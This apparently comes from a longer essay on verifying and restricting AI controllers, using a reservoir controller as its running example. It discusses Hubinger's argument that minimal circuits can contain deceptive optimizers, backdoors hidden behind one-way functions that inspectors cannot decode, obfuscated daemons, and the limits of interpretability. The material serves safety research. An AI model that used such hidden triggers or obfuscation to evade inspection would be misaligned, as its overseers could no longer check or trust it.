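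A network with few layers can carry out only a few steps of calculation in sequence, but it can still search, because each layer can do many calculations in parallel. One layer could estimate the scores of 1,024 fixed schedules, and ten rounds of pairwise comparison would then find the best. Networks can make these comparisons because the larger of *a* and *b* equals *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*), and a standard network unit computes max(0, *x*). To restrict search, the engineers would have to limit the width of the layers as well as their number.

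None of these classes protects the river by itself. "Open the intake fully whenever the level is below 88%" is a simpler rule than the one with two water levels, but it takes the river's entire flow in a dry month. Its advantage over the planner is that an engineer can see this problem just by reading the rule.

### Distilling a network into a program

Engineers could also train a network on the task and then distill some of its algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code. The *Singapore Consensus* lists this among its research priorities as verifiable program synthesis. Engineers would deploy the code instead of the network. The safety proof is about the code, so a distillation error may reduce performance but can't make the proof wrong.

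The method loses whatever nobody can write as code. In the same document's example, a physicist could program an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the image processing they use to recognize their mother. The document describes this loss as a form of capability reduction, which can be an advantage for safety. At the reservoir, a habit of storing water before a dry spell would be easy to write as code, but a network's skill at judging snowmelt from satellite pictures probably would not be.

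*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, provides some evidence that distillation can work even with partial understanding. The best-studied networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of three numbers, a trained network with 32 parameters is right 98.5% of the time, and analyzing it let the researchers build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. For lists of ten, they could not fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy, but they noticed that some of its units track the largest number in the list with one number left out. A somewhat larger network that they built around this idea reaches 99%. However, this task is easy to program directly, unlike running a reservoir from a long forecast.

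Deploying the program also avoids the need to show that the network matches it exactly. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied how many labeled examples it takes to certify that a learned rule equals the intended one. For some simple kinds of circuit, one gate more than necessary can make that number grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The extra gate may reverse the answer for just one combination of inputs, and examples can rule this out only if they include that combination.

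A distilled program can still contain a solver, so engineers who want to exclude one have to add a restriction such as a ban on loops.

### How much search does a computation limit allow?

Suppose the engineers let the controller simulate at most one million days each morning, and the intake has ten possible settings. A planner that tries every combination can look five days ahead, which takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 simulated days. A sixth day would bring the total to 1,111,110, over the limit. Planning the whole month this way would take about 10³⁰ simulated days.

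A better method can easily plan to the end of the month. Given one forecast of the river's flow, earlier decisions affect later days only by changing the water level. The planner can therefore work backwards from day 30, recording the best setting for each of 80 water-level bands on each day. This takes 80 bands × 10 settings × 30 days = 24,000 simulated days, so the controller could do it 41 times every morning.

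How far ahead a controller can search within the limit depends on its method, and a trained network may have found a better method than the engineers had in mind. They could set the limit at 1,000 simulated days, which would keep both methods from searching more than a few days ahead and still be far more than the simple rule needs. But a controller that keeps its intermediate results could then complete the calculation for a typical month over 24 mornings, so the engineers would have to limit its memory too.

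### Is the smallest circuit free of optimizers?

Instead of fixing a limit, engineers could pick the smallest controller that does the job and hope that it is too small to contain an optimizer with its own goals. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this hope is justified for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. He wanted to know whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals.

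Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether solving the problem is in its interest. If it is, a smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and just solve the problem, and that circuit could no longer decide not to.

Evan Hubinger gave a conditional answer against this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The argument has three steps:

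1. Suppose there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well on average contains a learning procedure. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the learning procedure finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts by drawing one of them at random. Performing well on the large task is the same as performing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one for the large task, and it sometimes behaves deceptively.

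The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but it need not search for small policies. Hubinger calls this problem "forwarding the guarantee". A verified controller has a similar problem when its children search harder than it does.

The first step assumes that learning takes fewer gates than storing answers. Suppose a circuit needs 1,000 gates to store the policy for one task and a million gates for a procedure that can learn the policy for any task. Storing takes fewer gates if there are fewer than 1,000 tasks, and learning takes fewer if there are more than 1,000.

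One reader doubted that the most efficient program would ever learn at run time, because it could contain the good policies directly. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where there are so many possible functions that storing the answers would be less efficient than moving downhill step by step. The reader accepted this, but still expected well-chosen shortcuts to beat general-purpose search. Another reader pointed out that the proof uses nothing specific to deception or search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. Whether either circuit is ever deceptive depends on the first two steps, which Hubinger supports with plausible examples rather than a proof.

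The first step probably doesn't apply to a controller for one reservoir, because the controller has too little variety to learn. A controller that is sold to 10,000 towns and has to learn each river from local data is closer to Hubinger's case. Christiano also thought the question had little direct importance, because real training methods favor simple programs more than efficient ones.

### Reading a trained network

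Engineers who want to keep the trained network can try to understand it well enough to rule out dangerous search. Some researchers have turned such understanding into proofs, which is a strict test of how good the understanding is.

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets most of the attention. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy with much less calculation than trying every input would take.

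| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the network's main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to simplify those parts | About 2 million | 70.2% |

A wrong explanation can't produce a false proof here, because the calculation gives a valid bound for any network. It can only make the bound weak. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this method to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned some abstract algebra, and the paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how one kind of layer, which earlier work had left unexplained, helps a network do clock arithmetic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the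 method for judging explanations from any source.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that looks like noise. Suppose 100 unexplained components can each change a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their effects are random, they typically add up to a change of about 1, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all change the score in the same direction and add up to 10. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can compound until the bound no longer rules anything out.

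These proofs are also about accuracy, so they still concern behavior, although they use the mechanism to establish it. To prove that a network does not search, researchers would need an explanation that leaves out nothing important. ARC considers the network with 32 parameters the largest in its collection that it more or less fully understands. The policies that Žikelić and colleagues verified together with their certificates are about 500 times as large, so researchers can currently prove facts about the behavior of much larger networks than they can fully understand.

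Researchers can also prove that part of a network accounts for the output of the whole. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input into a network and a copy with some components removed. A verifier then proves that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. They did this for small image classifiers. In these classifiers, the parts that earlier methods selected could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the input.

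Such a proof could show that a component suspected of internal search hardly affects the controller's output. But different parts of a network can each reproduce its output. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, one component alone gives exactly the output of all six, and so does a pair that doesn't include it. So even if a matching part does not search, the complete network might.

### How readable are large networks?

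Researchers often study a language model through an easier-to-read stand-in that imitates some of its layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable the resulting interpretations are by comparing the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. For one stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, the overlap in the worst layer was 27%, and it fell to 5% when another model reworded the whole sentence. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen came to look like one about workplace culture.

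They also used a verifier to bound the difference between a model's layer and its stand-in. Special training reduced that bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed the same. The model itself contributed to this, since 21% of the one-word changes also altered its next-word prediction.

In 2026, several researchers argued that the stand-ins may be unnecessary because single neurons are easier to read than most people had assumed. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes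 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons a model needs for each word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew about twentyfold. A person who wants to follow one step of a large model's reasoning therefore has more to read, even if each neuron is clear.

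Readable neurons would make search easier to find, but search depends on how a network's parts work together. For example, researchers studying a Sokoban-playing network could read its planned moves a year before they learned how it compares routes.

Partial understanding is useful for finding problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find behaviors that someone has hidden in a model by further training. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at understanding networks completely, and now gives more weight to uses such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

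### What inspection cannot find

Better tools will not remove every obstacle, because cryptography can hide behavior from someone who can read the whole program. Suppose a controller feeds its last 30 flow readings into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the result matches a stored code, the controller opens the main gate. An inspector can see the comparison but can't work out which readings would open the gate.

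Obfuscation goes further by scrambling a program so that readers can't tell what its parts are for. Christiano noted that if a daemon is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. This rules out the most natural way to prove that smallest circuits are safe, which is to show how to simplify any daemon. A reader replied that a smaller circuit could still exist.

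These limits rest on widely held assumptions about which calculations are hard, and they concern deliberately scrambled programs. Ordinary training might never produce anything like them. Engineers can also refuse any controller they can't read, so that the supplier has to make it readable. For example, a decision tree with 1,024 leaves is too small to hide a one-way function.

### Are such checks needed if the proof is sound?

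Supporters of verified control can object that checking or restricting the internal mechanism is unnecessary because a sound proof rules out the bad behavior whatever causes it, as davidad argued about inner misalignment. Work on proofs about behavior is also progressing faster. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that practical verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

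If "bounded" means that violations are rare, the objection is right as long as the world model is accurate. Checking the mechanism can't improve on a sound proof, but it can make one easier to find, because short programs without loops are easier to verify. It also offers some protection if the model is wrong. The simple rule rarely draws enough water to clog the intake with silt, and engineers who know nothing about silt can still see from the rule that it rarely draws much water.

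If "bounded" means that effects outside the specification are small, restricting the mechanism helps less reliably. The rule that opens the intake fully below 88% passes every restriction discussed here and still drains the river. Once the engineers know about the river, requiring 40% of the flow to stay in it works better than banning search, and lets the town keep a planner that meets nearly all its demand. Readable controllers help with harms nobody has thought of yet, because someone who reads the rule may ask what happens downstream.

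If "bounded" means that internal search is weak, a controller can be shown to be bounded only by checking or restricting its mechanism. Restrictions are most useful for controllers that create other programs. A contract that only limits the flow and sets a deadline lets each generation search harder than the last. The engineers could also require every child to be a program with no loops, at most 200 comparisons and no ability to create other programs. The checker can confirm this by reading the child's code, and no chain of ever stronger optimizers can start. However, the children can do only what such short programs can do, which may be enough for running pumps but not for writing software or talking with patients.
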